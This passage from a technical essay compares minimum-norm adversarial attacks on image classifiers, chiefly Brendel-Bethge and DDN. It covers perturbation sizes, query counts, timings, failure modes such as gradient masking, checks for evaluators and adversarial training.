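BB has the smaller median perturbation in ten of the 14 comparisons, DDN in three, and they tie in one. On five of the seven models, the difference is below 5% for both kinds of attack. Differences this small mean little, especially since BB had about 12,000 steps per image and DDN only 6,000. With one setting for all images, DDN has the smaller untargeted median on six of the seven models, so BB's narrow lead seems to depend on the extra tuning.

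Rony and colleagues had earlier measured a median of 1.44 for DDN on an undefended MNIST network of the same design, close to the 1.46 here. Their full-length C&W runs reached 1.41, slightly less than BB's 1.43. They trained their own copy of the network, so the comparison isn't exact, but BB probably wasn't finding the true minimum on this easy model either.

On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, DDN's median perturbation for untargeted attacks was 38% larger than BB's in the 2019 study and 28% larger in the 2021 study. For targeted attacks, the difference fell more, from 31% to 8%.

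The distances changed between the studies. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, the untargeted median fell by 0.09 for both attacks. Because the shift was the same for both, it probably came from different test images or a different copy of the model. On the MNIST model, BB's median rose by 17% and DDN's by 8%. BB's random starting images may explain some of its larger rise. Comparing BB with DDN within one study is therefore safer than comparing a 2019 number for one attack with a 2021 number for the other.

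DDN's clearest win is on the interval-bound network, where its untargeted median is about half of BB's. The shape of the perturbations may be one reason. The network's developers claimed 94.3% robust accuracy against changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel. If that claim holds, a successful perturbation must, for most images, change at least one pixel by more than 0.3. A perturbation with an L2 size of 0.79 can include at most six such changes, so DDN presumably succeeded with a few large ones. BB starts from a picture of another digit, which differs from the original in many pixels, and has to undo almost all of those differences. The L0 results on this network fit this explanation, since BB needed a median of 94 changed pixels and FMN needed five.

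### What counts as a query

For white-box attacks such as BB and DDN, the number of queries is only a rough measure of computing time. It matters more to an attacker who can only send inputs to someone else's model, because each query is an expense and might attract attention.

Pintor and colleagues count each forward pass as one query and leave out backward passes. Each DDN iteration and each BB step along the boundary therefore counts as one query, although it also needs a backward pass. BB's initial binary search adds up to ten queries, but these take less computation because they need no gradient.

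Brendel and colleagues use the term less clearly. They compare BB's "queries" with C&W's "iterations" in the same sentence, and they include the queries that BB needs to find the boundary. This suggests that they were also counting forward passes. A NeurIPS reviewer complained that their claims about query efficiency were hard to understand because the paper didn't clearly separate white-box from black-box attacks.

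Both studies also plot the distance reached against the number of queries, using the best available result at each point. Suppose a large trust region brings BB's distance down to 0.9 after ten queries but never below 0.85, while a small one is still at 2.0 after ten queries and eventually reaches 0.7. The combined curve shows 0.9 after ten queries and 0.7 at the end, although neither run achieved both. Someone who wants the curve's results has to make the queries for all of the runs.

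### How quickly the attacks converge

Pintor and colleagues measured how many queries each attack needed to come within 10% of its own result after 1,000 queries:

| Model | BB, untargeted | DDN, untargeted | BB, targeted | DDN, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, MNIST | 20 | 12 | 21 | 12 |
| Mądry, MNIST | 24 | 136 | 61 | 149 |
| Rony, MNIST | 20 | 15 | 20 | 26 |
| Interval bounds, MNIST | 337 | 474 | 692 | 670 |
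| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 22 | 13 | 26 | 18 |
| Carmon, CIFAR-10 | 23 | 20 | 27 | 19 |
| Rony, CIFAR-10 | 22 | 4 | 29 | 18 |

DDN needed fewer queries than BB on five of the seven models in both the untargeted and the targeted case. Much of BB's disadvantage comes from its binary search. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, BB used 22 queries and DDN used 13. If the search uses all ten steps, only 12 of BB's queries are steps along the boundary, so BB needs about 12 backward passes, compared with 13 for DDN.

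DDN's count of four on Rony and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model is low largely because one of the five starting radii, 1, happened to be close to the final median of 0.91. For a typical image, the first query finds no error and raises the radius to 1.05. If the second finds an error, the radius falls to 0.9975, which is within 10% of 0.91. An evaluator who started from a radius of 0.03 would need about 70 increases to get that close.

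The 136 queries on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model have a different cause. Growing the radius from 1 to 1.71 takes only 11 increases, so DDN must have spent most of its queries looking for a better direction. BB needed only 24 queries to bring its median within 10% of 1.34, or at most 1.47, while DDN's median was still 1.71 after 1,000 queries. On this model, a short BB run therefore found a smaller median perturbation than a long DDN run, provided that each had the same per-image tuning as in the study.

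Each attack's query count is measured against its own final result, so a low count doesn't always mean a good attack. On the interval-bound network, BB needed fewer queries than DDN in the untargeted case (337 compared with 474), but its final median perturbation was twice as large. The high counts also suggest that neither attack had finished improving on this network after 1,000 queries.

Brendel and colleagues wrote in 2019 that BB in L2 generally needs about 10 to 20 queries to nearly converge. The 2021 results mostly support this, with untargeted counts of 20 to 24 on six of the seven models. The slightly higher counts could come from the random starting images, which tend to be further away than the nearest ones. The claim fails badly on the interval-bound network, and the targeted attack on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model also needed three times as many queries as the upper end of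 the range.

Their other claim about queries, that BB is at least on par with DDN, is less well supported. They single out Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model as one where BB does particularly well, and the claim is true there. On most of the models in the 2021 study, however, DDN converged sooner.

### What BB's inner solver adds

Brendel and colleagues claim that BB's inner solver adds little to the run time of a PGD-style attack. The 2021 timings, from one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, can be used to test this by comparing BB with DDN, because a DDN iteration does nearly the same work as a PGD step.

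| Model | BB, untargeted | DDN, untargeted | BB, targeted | DDN, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, MNIST | 4.4 ms | 3.4 ms | 26.2 ms | 3.4 ms |
| Mądry, MNIST | 4.2 ms | 3.3 ms | 26.8 ms | 3.4 ms |
| Rony, MNIST | 5.0 ms | 4.3 ms | 27.2 ms | 4.3 ms |
| Interval bounds, MNIST | 12.4 ms | 8.6 ms | 31.0 ms | 8.6 ms |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 26.6 ms | 24.1 ms | 48.7 ms | 23.6 ms |
| Carmon, CIFAR-10 | 31.8 ms | 29.6 ms | 54.4 ms | 29.6 ms |
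| Rony, CIFAR-10 | 31.9 ms | 29.5 ms | 54.1 ms | 29.5 ms |

In the untargeted case, BB took 7% to 10% more time per query than DDN on the CIFAR-10 models, so the claim is fair there. On the MNIST models, it took 17% to 44% more. The MNIST networks run much faster, so the same extra work makes up a larger share of the total time.

The claim is wrong for BB's L-infinity version, at least in the implementation Pintor and colleagues used. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, that version took 61.3 ms per query, while FMN, which is essentially PGD with a changing budget, took 24.8 ms. The solver's binary search at every step probably accounts for much of the extra time.

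The targeted L2 timings are puzzling. DDN took about the same time with or without a target, as expected, but BB took roughly 22 ms longer per query with a target on six of the seven models and 19 ms longer on the interval-bound network. A target only changes which two logits define the boundary, so the solver does the same kind of work either way. The extra time also hardly depended on the size of the problem, although a CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many values as an MNIST image and the CIFAR-10 models are several times slower.

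Such a uniform increase looks more like fixed overhead from the software or set-up than work BB has to do at each step. Possible sources are the search for starting images in the target class and the compilation of the solver, which wielandbrendel's code does with Numba when the solver first runs. Pintor and colleagues attribute BB's slowness to its "costly inner projections", but that doesn't explain why adding a target makes it so much slower.

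### Finding a starting point

Only BB has to find a misclassified starting image, which takes extra computation. Choosing the nearest suitable image in the dataset, as Brendel and colleagues did, requires the predicted class of every candidate. An evaluator can compute these predictions once and reuse them. For example, classifying 10,000 candidates for an attack on 1,000 images adds an average of ten forward passes per attacked image, as many as the binary search uses. Measuring distances to the candidates takes further time but no passes through the model.

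A targeted attack needs a candidate in the target class. According to the usage notes in *brendel bethge attack*, finding one often takes many batches of images, especially with targets. This is a minor problem with ten classes but a larger one with ImageNet's thousand, where a batch of 20 images can cover at most 2% of the classes.

Starting from random noise requires no dataset, but in the code from October 2019, wielandbrendel's loop for redrawing the noise never runs the model on the new image, so it runs forever if the first draw doesn't fool the model. A message in the same code recommends starting from the output of DeepFool or the fast gradient sign method instead, which might be better and need fewer queries. The computation used by that other attack then belongs in BB's total.

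The binary search that follows often takes fewer than ten steps. The code stops it when the gap between the true class's logit and the highest logit among the other classes is less than 10% of the true class's logit. If those logits are 4.0 and 3.7, for example, the gap is 7.5% and the search ends.

### Total time on two models

Multiplying the number of queries by the time per query gives a rough total for coming within 10% of the final result:

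| Model | Goal | Attack | Queries | Time per query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | untargeted | BB | 22 | 26.6 ms | 0.59 s |
| | | DDN | 13 | 24.1 ms | 0.31 s |
| | targeted | BB | 26 | 48.7 ms | 1.27 s |
| | | DDN | 18 | 23.6 ms | 0.42 s |
| Mądry, MNIST | untargeted | BB | 24 | 4.2 ms | 0.10 s |
| | | DDN | 136 | 3.3 ms | 0.45 s |
| | targeted | BB | 61 | 26.8 ms | 1.63 s |
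| | | DDN | 149 | 3.4 ms | 0.50 s |

On the CIFAR-10 model, DDN takes about half as long as BB in untargeted attacks and a third as long in targeted ones, and its median perturbation is only 2% larger. On the MNIST model, BB is 4.5 times faster than DDN in untargeted attacks and finds much smaller perturbations. In targeted attacks, DDN is about three times faster, but BB's perturbations are 7% smaller.

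The total times for targeted BB runs are the least certain. The extra 22 ms per query may be a fixed set-up time spread over a run of 1,000 queries. If so, it adds about 22 seconds to each run, however short the run is. Without it, the targeted BB attack on the MNIST model would take about a quarter of a second, half as long as DDN. An evaluator who plans many targeted BB runs should time the set-up separately.

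These totals are for a single run, whereas the medians come from the best of ten or 12 runs. On the CIFAR-10 model, full tuning takes roughly 12,000 queries and 320 seconds for BB, compared with 6,000 queries and 145 seconds for DDN. In the untargeted case, BB took about three minutes longer and reached a median of 0.63, compared with 0.64 for DDN.

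## When do the two attacks give misleading results?

Any error in DDN or BB makes the model look more robust than it is. Some errors come from poor settings or too few runs of the attack, and others come from the model itself.

### One setting for every image

In their 2021 study, Pintor and colleagues tuned the attacks for each image, but they also reported results with the same settings for all images, which is cheaper and more practical. These are the median L2 distances for untargeted attacks:

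| Model | BB, tuned per image | BB, one setting | Increase | DDN, tuned per image | DDN, one setting | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, MNIST | 1.43 | 1.75 | 22% | 1.46 | 1.47 | 1% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 1.34 | 1.82 | 36% | 1.71 | 2.01 | 18% |
| Rony, MNIST | 2.61 | 3.02 | 16% | 2.56 | 2.62 | 2% |
| Interval bounds, MNIST | 1.61 | 4.57 | 184% | 0.79 | 1.15 | 46% |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 37% | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3% |
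| Carmon, CIFAR-10 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 36% | 0.73 | 0.77 | 5% |
| Rony, CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 21% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0% |

DDN's median rises by 5% or less on five of the seven models. BB's median rises by 36% or more on each of the four models trained to resist L-infinity changes, and by 16% to 22% on the other three. BB does worst on the interval-bound network, where its median of 4.57 is at least 5.8 times too large, since DDN found perturbations of 0.79 or smaller for half of the images.

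These results conflict with what Brendel and colleagues reported in 2019. Compared with the best of all 40 runs per image, BB performed about 4% worse with one setting and five repeats, and 15% to 19% worse with one setting and a single run. So the repeats mattered more than the tuning. BB's performance fell by less than 15% when the trust radius was 100 times larger or smaller than its best value, while C&W's fell by almost 50% when its learning rate was off by a factor of ten.

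BB tolerates large trust radii, perhaps partly because a large enough radius doesn't limit the steps at all. A radius that is too small is more dangerous because the attack may run out of steps before it gets near the original image.

DDN has a similar problem if its starting radius is far from the right distance. In that case, the radius is still falling by about 5% at every iteration when the run ends, which is easy to spot.

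### Does the starting image explain the conflict?

BB started from the nearest suitable image in the 2019 study and from a random one in the 2021 study. With a random start, BB usually has more differences to undo and is more likely to end up on a poor part of the boundary.

BB's results in the other norms give this explanation some support. These are its untargeted medians in the 2021 study:

| Norm | Mądry MNIST, tuned per image | Mądry MNIST, one setting | Mądry CIFAR-10, tuned per image | Mądry CIFAR-10, one setting |
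|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.330 | 0.336 | 0.032 | 0.044 |
| L2 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| L1 | 5.81 | 49.83 | 3.75 | 7.02 |
| L0 | 8 | 152 | 8 | 28 |

If BB fails to remove many small differences left over from the starting image, they don't increase the L-infinity distance as long as another pixel has changed more. In L1 they add up, and in L0 each counts as much as a change from black to white. Using one setting does worsen the results far more in L1 and L0 than in L2 and L-infinity.

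But other evidence doesn't fit. In L0, the 2019 study reported a median of 56 changed pixels on the same MNIST model, even though it used the nearest starting images and up to 40 runs per image. The 2021 study got eight with random starting images and 12 runs. The 2019 repeats also all started from the same image, so the extra loss from using a single run must have come from randomness elsewhere in the attack.

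My best guess is that starting images explain part of the conflict in L2, especially when the trust radius is small. Neither study changed the starting image while keeping everything else the same. An evaluator can test this with little compute by running BB on 100 images from both kinds of starting point with the same settings.

### Stopping at the wrong part of the boundary

BB and DDN can both stop at a boundary point that isn't the nearest one. Suppose a model has three classes and takes two pixels, $z_1$ and $z_2$, as input. The original input is (0.2, 0.2), and the true class leads class A by $10(0.8 - z_1)$ and class B by $100(0.5 - z_2)$. The model stops predicting the true class once $z_1$ exceeds 0.8 or $z_2$ exceeds 0.5. The nearest boundary point is (0.2, 0.5), at a distance of 0.3, but the distance also has a local minimum of 0.6 at (0.8, 0.2).

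Starting BB from the nearest image is a sensible rule, but it can pick the worse of two starting points. Suppose BB can start from (0.85, 0.25) or (0.3, 0.9). The first is nearer to the original. The binary search from there leads to (0.8, 0.246), and BB then moves along the boundary to (0.8, 0.2), where it stops because the path back to the original is perpendicular to the boundary. To reach the better solution, BB would have to pass the corner at (0.8, 0.5), which is farther from the original, at a distance of 0.67, and BB doesn't take steps that are predicted to increase the distance. From (0.3, 0.9), the search leads to (0.243, 0.5), and BB then reaches the better solution.

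DDN gets this example wrong too. At the original input, the true class leads A by 6 and B by 30, so A contributes billions of times as much as B to the cross-entropy gradient. DDN therefore changes almost only the first pixel and ends at a distance of 0.6. More iterations or a different starting radius would not help. A targeted attack on B would find the distance of 0.3. Attacking every wrong class and keeping the smallest perturbation is therefore a useful check. This takes nine runs per image for a ten-class model, and it can still miss a closer point if the boundary with a single class has several local minima.

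No fast algorithm is likely to remove this problem entirely. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network built from ReLUs, simple units that replace negative inputs with zero, has an adversarial example within a given distance. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof concerns the worst case, so attacks may still get close to the minimum on ordinary networks.

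### Gradient masking

Brendel and colleagues argue that gradients are more reliable near the boundary. This is a good argument against C&W, which can get stuck far from the boundary. In the 2019 study, C&W's median perturbation size on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model was 3.24, almost three times BB's. The argument is weaker against DDN, because DDN also spends most of a typical run close to the boundary, once its radius has reached about the right size.

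Being near the boundary is not enough for BB to beat DDN on every model that masks its gradients. Of the two MNIST models on which the attacks differ most, BB has the smaller median perturbation on Mądry and colleagues' model, but DDN has the smaller one on the interval-bound network.

Independent studies have found evidence of masking in models like the first. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that MNIST models trained against L-infinity attacks learn representations that mask gradients for attacks in other norms. When they trained a model against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together, it appeared to resist all three, but its accuracy was only 52% under attacks that don't use gradients. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) traces such failures to thresholding filters in a network's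 first layer. Models with more of these filters were more vulnerable to L1 and L2 attacks that use only the predicted class.

A thresholding filter might compute $\max(0, z - 0.3)$ for a pixel value $z$. For a black pixel, the output stays zero until the pixel exceeds 0.3, so the gradient there is zero. Such a filter is a good defence against small changes to every pixel. But an L2 attack can change a few pixels by a large amount, such as raising them to 0.8, where the output is 0.5. The gradient at the original image doesn't indicate that this would work.

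DDN starts at the original image, where it may fail to change the pixels it needs to because their gradients are zero. BB starts from another digit, in which many of these pixels are already bright and have nonzero gradients. BB's advantage on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model could therefore come from its starting point rather than from following the boundary. FMN's median on this model is consistent with this: it was 1.23, lower than BB's, although FMN doesn't follow the boundary as BB does. FMN differs from DDN in using the logit margin instead of cross-entropy, and Pintor and colleagues ran it from both the original image and a misclassified one.

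The results on the interval-bound network are harder to explain. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hinder FMN on this model, but DDN starts from the same images and did best. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), another attack that follows the boundary, had a median of 2.97, even worse than BB's, so staying close to the boundary wasn't enough to do well on this model.

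BB can also give misleading results when the decision boundary is jagged. One defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, note that tiny changes to the input then cause large jumps in the predictions. A gradient computed on such a boundary describes only a tiny piece of it, so BB's flat approximation fails after a very short step.

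### When cross-entropy saturates

DDN rescales the gradient, so it can still work when the loss is nearly flat, but rescaling does not help if rounding errors change the gradient's direction or reduce the gradient to zero.

Neural networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers. Once the logit margin exceeds about 17, the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1. The part of the cross-entropy gradient that lowers the true class's logit then disappears, and only the part that raises the other logits remains. DDN still gets a direction, but it may be a poor one. At a margin of about 100, the probabilities of the wrong classes also round to zero, and DDN gets no direction.

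Tramèr and colleagues found margins this large in one of the thirteen published defences they examined. Its highest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200. A wrong class then has a probability of about $10^{-87}$, far below the smallest positive number that the 32-bit format can store. Dividing the logits by a large constant reduced the defence's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%. The model classifies an image by comparing its features with a target vector for each class, so the next attack targeted the distances to these vectors directly. This brought accuracy below 0.5% at an L-infinity budget of 0.031.

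The same division of the logits is a good test for DDN. It doesn't change the true distances, so an attack that works properly should find about the same perturbations as before. If DDN's distances fall sharply, saturation was distorting its earlier results.

BB mostly avoids this problem because it uses the logit margin and works near the boundary, where the margin is close to zero. Flat regions in the logits themselves, such as those that thresholding filters create, can still affect it.

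### Attacks that fail together

Running several attacks gives little protection against misleading results if they all work the same way. The developers of a defence called Ensemble Diversity trained several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, hoping that no small perturbation would fool them all. They tested it with many attacks, but three of the main ones were PGD and its close relatives BIM, which starts from the original image instead of a random point, and MIM, which adds momentum. Each ran for only ten iterations.

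Tramèr and colleagues noticed two odd results. The ensemble seemed more robust than a leading model trained on adversarial examples, and BIM did better than PGD although they differ only in where they start. Both suggested that the attacks hadn't converged. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the strongest ensemble on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 0.01, improving the attack in stages:

| Attack | Accuracy |
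|---|---|
| Result reported by the developers | 48% |
| PGD with steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 iterations | 20% |
| 250 iterations | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| BB with 20 steps on the remaining images | 5% |
| BB repeated a few times | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 iterations didn't help, so it had converged, but even with three runs per image it missed errors on 7% of the images, all of which BB found. BB started from large perturbations that a short PGD run had produced with a budget of 0.15, then moved inwards along the boundary.

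Wieland Brendel was one of the four researchers, so the team knew how to use BB well. The table also shows that most of the drop in accuracy came from better PGD settings, which lowered it by 41 points before BB lowered it by another seven. Tramèr and colleagues didn't try DDN, which works only in L2. Like PGD, DDN takes gradient steps outwards from the original image, so it probably fails in some of the same cases, and PGD would be a poor check on a DDN result.

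### Comparison with exact distances

The best test of an attack is to compare the distances it finds with the true minimum. Marro and Lombardi did this for BB's L-infinity version, using MIPVerify, a program that finds the nearest adversarial example exactly by solving a large optimization problem. They trained nine small networks on MNIST and nine on CIFAR-10 and attacked about 2,250 images from each dataset. Finding the exact solutions took so much computation that the experiments used about 45,000 processor-core hours.

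They ran seven methods: BB, PGD, BIM, C&W, DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method and random noise. Each had a slow set of settings, meant to find the smallest perturbations, and a fast one. This is how far the average distance exceeded the true minimum:

| Attack | MNIST, slow | MNIST, fast | CIFAR-10, slow | CIFAR-10, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BB | 18.5% | 18.7% | 509% | 51% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
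| C&W | 17.5% | 22.6% | 10.7% | 17.4% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 21.6% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Best of all seven | 4.1% | 4.7% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Best of the six without BB | 6.8% | 7.9% | 2.5% | 4.1% |

With the slow settings on CIFAR-10, BB's distances averaged six times the true minimum, probably because the trust radius was too small. The slow settings appear to combine 5,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001, compared with 200 steps and 0.001 for the fast ones. Under the rule in BB's original code, the smaller rate gives a trust radius of about 0.03 for a CIFAR-10 image. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, a step of that size changes each value by only about 0.0006. The learning rate also seems to fall by a quarter every 50 steps, so all 5,000 steps together move no further than 200 full-sized steps would, or about 0.11 per value. BB started from noise, which can easily be further away than that.

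Brendel and colleagues found that changing the learning rate by a factor of 100 did little harm to BB's results. The two learning rates here also differ by a factor of 100, but BB's distances were about four times as large with the smaller one, so the finding doesn't hold for every starting point. A small trust region may be adequate when BB starts from the nearest image of another class but useless when it starts from distant noise.

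On MNIST, BB's errors were concentrated in a minority of images. With the slow settings, it came within 1/255 of the true minimum on 59% of them, more than any other single attack, but its average error was larger than PGD's. A median can hide this because it doesn't depend on how bad the worst results are. An evaluator also can't correct for BB's errors afterwards, because they vary too much. Marro and Lombardi point out that an attack that always overestimated by 10% would be almost as good as an exact one. A straight-line fit between BB's distances and the true ones explained 81% of the variation on MNIST and only 17% on CIFAR-10 with the slow settings. For all seven methods together, the fit explained about 99% or more.

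BB was still very useful in the group. On MNIST, leaving it out increased the error more than leaving out any other attack did. On CIFAR-10 with the fast settings, BB was off by 51% and DeepFool by 6.1%, but taking the better of their two results for each image reduced the error to 2.5%, so they evidently failed on different images.

The attacks also overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example more on adversarially trained models. The combined error of the seven methods was larger after this training for all six network designs. On one MNIST design, it was 4.5% with ordinary training and 8.8% with adversarial training. Imperfect attacks therefore exaggerate the benefit of adversarial training, though only slightly here.

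These results aren't direct evidence about DDN, which Marro and Lombardi didn't test, or about BB in L2. Their networks had at most about 80,000 parameters, and most were much smaller. Marro and Lombardi also left out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases in which MIPVerify couldn't prove that it had found the minimum, and these may have been harder for the attacks too. On larger or more heavily defended models, the errors for a group of attacks would probably be larger than the 2% to 5% found here.

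### Checks before trusting a distance

The first step is to rerun the attack in a different way. For BB, this means using new starting images. If one starting image in five leads to the nearest part of the boundary, a single run misses it 80% of the time, and three runs all miss it 51% of the time. It takes 14 runs to bring the risk below 5%. DDN has no randomness, so an evaluator has to vary the starting radius or number of iterations, or add a small random perturbation at the start.

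If doubling the number of steps lowers the median by more than a percent or so, the attack had not converged in the first run. But a stable result can still be wrong. On MNIST, Marro and Lombardi's slow and fast settings for BB gave average errors of 18.5% and 18.7%, so this check would not have revealed these errors.

The most useful check is therefore to run a second attack of a different kind. DDN and BB complement each other because they approach the boundary from opposite sides. The evaluator should keep the smaller perturbation for each image and count how often each attack finds it. If the second attack finds much smaller perturbations for many images, neither attack is reliable enough alone, and a third may find even smaller ones. When gradient masking is a concern, the third attack should use no gradients, as with the Boundary Attack, and should be run on at least a small sample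 of images.

Every median should be reported with the attack's success rate, because the median can look ordinary even if the attack fails on 400 of 1,000 images and each failure counts as an infinite distance. A script can also wrongly count failures as zero if it measures the distance to whatever image the attack returns and a failed attack returns the original. An attack with no size limit should always succeed, so any failures need an explanation. BB succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image even with the slow settings that made its distances six times too large, so a 100% success rate doesn't prove that an attack performed well. Reporting the 90th percentile as well as the median would help expose such errors.

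Accuracy above zero at a very large budget is another warning sign. A defence based on error-correcting codes had a reported accuracy of almost 40% at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image grey. Its developers took the steep fall in accuracy up to that point as evidence against gradient masking, but Tramèr and colleagues concluded the opposite because accuracy should have reached zero. They found that the implementation computed logarithms of probabilities in a numerically unstable way. After they removed the unstable steps, changed the loss, attacked each wrong class five times and kept any adversarial example found along the way, accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to below 5%.

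Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, propose six indicators that automatically detect when a gradient-based attack has gone wrong, and a fix for each kind of failure. They tested the indicators on more than 15 models in three application areas and found two kinds of failure that affect many popular implementations. AttackBench, a later benchmark of attacks, also found faulty implementations, so an evaluator should check the code as well as the settings.

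## Can minimum-norm attacks train more robust models?

Adversarial training means training a classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels. It requires new examples throughout, because every weight update changes which images fool the model. Rony and colleagues wanted DDN to be fast enough to generate them. In 2018, it took L2 perturbations about 40% larger to fool their DDN-trained models than to fool the models of Mądry and colleagues. Much of that difference may come from the choice of norm rather than from DDN.

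### The worst point or the nearest error

Mądry and colleagues train against a fixed-budget attack. They look for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta, y)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. PGD searches for the worst point around each training image, and the trainer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss there. A result called Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, since lowering the loss at the worst point also lowers the worst loss in the whole ball. Real networks aren't smooth and PGD finds the worst point only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training anyway.

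DDN training uses the nearest misclassified point instead. If DDN's perturbation $\delta^*$ is longer than a maximum norm $\varepsilon$, the trainer shortens it to $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[L_\theta(x + c\,\delta^*, y)\right], \qquad c = \min\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta^*\|_2}\right).$$

The idea is to push the decision boundary a little further from the image at each step.

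In the two-pixel model, the boundary is 0.179 from the original input. With a budget of 0.5, the worst point lies far beyond the boundary, at a logit margin of −7.18 and a cross-entropy loss of 7.18. DDN training would use the point on the boundary, where the loss is 0.69. With a budget of 0.1, the boundary is out of reach, so DDN training would also use the worst point, 0.1 from the original.

DDN training and fixed-budget training differ mainly on images whose nearest adversarial example lies within the budget. Rony and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 39.9% of test images under perturbations with an L2 norm of 1, the maximum used in training. For roughly that share of images, DDN training had become close to fixed-budget L2 training by the end.

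### Why the attack has to be cheap

An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass per image. A 100-step attack adds 100 more of each, so training takes about 100 times as much computation. At the speeds Rony and colleagues measured on their small CIFAR-10 network, attacking all 50,000 training images once would take about four minutes with DDN and 25 hours with the full C&W attack. Thirty rounds of training would take two hours with DDN and a month with C&W.

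DDN takes little compute for a minimum-norm attack, but training with it can still take much more than training with PGD. Mądry and colleagues used 7 PGD steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, so a CIFAR-10 training step with 100 DDN iterations needs about 13 times as many passes as one of theirs. Using a single attack step doesn't work well, however. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on examples from the one-step fast gradient sign method with a large budget, the networks overfitted to those examples and had no robustness against PGD.

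BB fits less well into a training loop. It needs a misclassified starting image, and stored predictions go out of date whenever the weights change. A trainer could probably take starting images from the same batch, so this is only an inconvenience. The inner solver's compute is also manageable in L2.

BB seems to need more tuning than DDN, which is probably the bigger problem, since nobody can tune an attack separately for every image at every training step. The main reason to train with BB would be that it works in norms other than L2, but its L-infinity solver is much slower.

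### The 2018 results

Rony and colleagues ran 100 DDN iterations on every training batch, with a maximum norm of 2.4 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10. They trained the MNIST model this way for 50 epochs, or passes through the training set. To save time on CIFAR-10, they first trained on clean images for 200 epochs, then with DDN for a final 30.

They then attacked each model with C&W, DeepFool and 1,000 iterations of DDN, and kept the smallest perturbation for each image:

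| Model | Clean accuracy | Median L2 | Robust accuracy, smaller budget | Robust accuracy, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 99.4% | 1.39 | 40.8% | 9.2% |
| MNIST, Mądry | 98.5% | 1.83 | 67.3% | 38.6% |
| MNIST, DDN-trained | 99.0% | 2.55 | 87.2% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | not given | 0.12 | 0.1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry | 87.3% | 0.58 | 56.1% | 24.4% |
| CIFAR-10, DDN-trained | 89.0% | 0.82 | 67.6% | 39.9% |

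(The budgets are 1.5 and 2.0 for MNIST, and 0.5 and 1.0 for CIFAR-10.)

The DDN-trained models were more robust and slightly more accurate on clean images. Their robustness doesn't seem to be limited to the attack used in training. On CIFAR-10, the DDN-trained model's robust accuracy at a perturbation norm of 0.5 was 68.0% under DDN and 67.9% under C&W.

### Was the comparison fair?

Mądry and colleagues trained their models against L-infinity attacks, with budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They also tested the models against L2 attacks but didn't train them on any. Rony and colleagues both trained and tested in L2, which gave their models a large advantage. An L2 perturbation of 0.5 can change a single pixel value by 0.5, which is 16 times the largest change that Mądry and colleagues allowed when training their CIFAR-10 model.

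The results therefore show, unsurprisingly, that training for L2 improves L2 robustness. They don't show that the nearest error is a better training example than the worst point, because Rony and colleagues didn't include a model trained with PGD in L2.

The networks differed too, although this probably matters less. On CIFAR-10, Rony and colleagues used a 28-layer Wide ResNet, and Mądry and colleagues used a modified 34-layer one. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks become more robust under adversarial training, so any effect of size should have favoured their model. On MNIST, the DDN-trained network was larger.

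Stronger attacks have since widened the gap on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues reported that their model kept "quite good accuracy" even at an L2 size of 4.5, but BB later found a median distance of 1.15. Pintor and colleagues' FMN attack lowered the DDN-trained model's median only from 2.55 to 2.50. At least in L2, DDN training doesn't seem to have caused the gradient masking that made the other model look so strong.

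The DDN-trained CIFAR-10 model has also kept most of its measured robustness in later tests. In 2021, Pintor and colleagues still counted it among the state-of-the-art robust models. At a perturbation norm of 0.5, they listed a claimed robust accuracy of 67.9%, a best evaluation to date of 66.4%, and 65.5% under their own attack. The 67.9% matches the 2018 result for C&W alone. The three attacks together had already given 67.6%, so the drop from the 2018 evaluation was about two points. Pintor and colleagues used only 1,000 test images, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference between 66.4% and 65.5% could be noise if the earlier evaluation used other images. Either way, the model did much better than the many defences whose robust accuracy later fell close to zero.

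### Max-margin training

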